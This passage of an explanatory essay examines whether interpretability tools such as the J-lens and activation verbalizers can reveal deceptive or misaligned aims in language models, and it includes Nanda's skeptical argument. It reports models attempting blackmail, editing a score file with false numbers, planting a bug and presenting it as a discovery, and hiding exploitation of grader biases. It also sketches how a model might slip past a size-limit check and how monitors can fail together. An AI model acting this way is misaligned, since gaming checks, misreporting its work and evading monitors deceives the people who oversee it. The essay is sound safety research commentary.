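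They then suppressed 28 directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 percent. The model had attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the change, and afterwards it did so in 13. It still refused in the great majority of runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test explains only part of its good behaviour. Even so, an overseer could not have learned this from the model's answers, or from a list of its stored facts, since a model can know what blackmail is for any number of reasons.

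In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers. In another case, the model failed to find a bug, then planted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course.

The lens also detected tendencies that developers had deliberately trained into models. One model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. At the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests, where there was nothing to cheat on, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which hardly ever appeared for a normal model. Another model had learned to exploit the biases of the automatic graders used in its training, and to hide this. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of its answers, even to questions such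 as 17 times 23. Neither word ever appeared for the comparison model, and the logit lens found neither. These are perhaps the closest results so far to reading a standing goal. However, the researchers knew what each model had learned and could choose which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice "bias" among words such as "assistant" and "chat".

The readings are also lists of words, without the attitudes Chalmers asks for. When Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection", and the model had correctly identified someone else's deception. "Fake" and "fraud" also appeared when Opus 4.6 was passing off its own approval of an action as a human's. In the safety check example, "skip" and "large" could appear whether the model was about to report the flaw or exploit it. An overseer would need the surrounding text, and often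 the action itself, to tell the difference.

### Practised behaviour may not appear

The researchers do not think monitoring the J-space is sufficient. They point out that well-practised computations can run without it, and that a misaligned behaviour might too if training reinforced it enough.

One of their experiments shows how this could happen. The model read text with lines of a fixed width and had to continue it. It broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of the width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

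The same could happen with the safety check. If training had rewarded a coding model thousands of times for files that got past the check, padding a file could become as routine as breaking a line. The fact about the size limit would still affect what the model did, but neither "check" nor "skip" would appear in the lens. Nobody knows how much repetition this would take, and the researchers say they can't predict which tasks will use the J-space.

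The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. Some of its readings make no sense to anyone, and the researchers don't know whether these are noise or something they have failed to recognise.

Training can also change what the lens shows. Researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" then appeared more often in its J-space during uninterrupted tasks, and its score for dishonesty in one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing those words brought the score back to 0.22, so in this case they did affect the model's behaviour. But a developer who trained a model until its readings looked good, without checking its behaviour in the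 same way, might end up with reassuring words that had little connection to what the model did.

### Turning activations into sentences

Some methods describe an activation in full sentences, which could in principle express "I will pad the file because the check skips large ones". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mentions three kinds of these methods.

The simplest way to have a model explain an activation is to write a prompt that asks for the explanation and leaves a gap for the activation. Researchers copy the activation from another run into the gap and let the model continue the text. This needs no extra training, but the model will usually write something plausible whether or not the activation supports it.

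A second method trains a separate model to answer questions about activations. An auditor could ask, "Is the model trying to avoid the check?" Such a model is a reporter in ARC's sense and has the same problem. If it is trained only on cases where people know the right answer, it may learn to report what a person would conclude from the prompt instead of what the activation contains.

A natural-language autoencoder can be trained without known right answers. One network turns an activation into text, another reconstructs the activation from that text alone, and training rewards both when the reconstruction is close to the original. A description that leaves out something important should therefore make the reconstruction worse. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so the networks could come to rely on wording that helps rebuild the activation but means something else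 to a human reader.

All of these can express relations that a list of single words can't. They also require many more resources than the J-lens and have a greater risk of confabulation, meaning fluent statements with no basis in the activation. An overseer could test a description by changing the part of the activation it refers to. If the description mentions the size limit, for example, the overseer could change that part and see whether the model stops padding the file.

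### Whether interpretability can catch a deceptive model

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who helped found the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, once believed that it offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that it probably doesn't, at least with current research approaches and for systems much more capable than people. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

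Nanda accepts the common premise that a deceptive system could say whatever people want to hear, while faking its internal processes seems much harder. But Nanda thinks those who conclude that people must therefore rely on internal evidence hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than their own tools for examining a model's internals. Superposition and the errors in those tools prevent confident conclusions even about a model that isn't trying to hide anything.

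It is especially hard to show that a model has no plan to evade a safety check. An auditor who finds such a plan has learned something definite, but one who doesn't may have overlooked it, and it isn't clear whether understanding 99 percent of the model would be enough to rule it out. In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggested that if people understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that the best explanations so far accounted for perhaps 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts they addressed. Nanda added that an apparently complete description can still include things that nobody has understood.

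Another reader pointed to probes that had detected strategic deception with 95 to 99 percent accuracy. Nanda thought such results might be possible in a well-studied setting, but would be shocked if probes were more than 99 percent accurate in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

Even 99 percent accuracy may not be enough on its own. Suppose the company's model writes a million files, of which 100 are attempts to get past the check. A detector that catches 99 percent of the attempts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other files would flag about 10,100 files, of which only 99 would be real attempts. The detector would still be useful, because people could examine 10,100 files more closely than a million, but no single flag would justify much confidence that the model was scheming.

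Nanda doesn't recommend giving up on interpretability. Internal readings can add evidence whose errors differ from those of other methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, setting traps for it, or asking several copies the same question and comparing their answers. They may help most with systems that are dangerous but not yet far beyond human ability. Another comment on the post suggests that internal evidence could be better than it looks in research, because companies put great effort into making a model's answers sound friendly and much less into shaping its activations. The activations may therefore be less misleading than the answers. Nanda agreed in principle. This advantage would shrink if developers also started training models on their internal readings.

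A partial reading adds less if it fails in the same cases as the other methods. Suppose one monitor reads the model's written reasoning, another reads the J-space, and each misses 20 percent of attempts. Together they would miss only 4 percent if their failures were independent, but still 20 percent if they missed the same attempts. Practised behaviour is likely to cause shared failures, since a model that pads files out of habit may neither write about the padding nor represent it in the J-space. A rule that flags any file just over one megabyte would catch the padding anyway, but somebody has to know about the flaw to write that rule. An audit of what the model has stored could help uncover the flaw, even if it reveals nothing about the model's aims.
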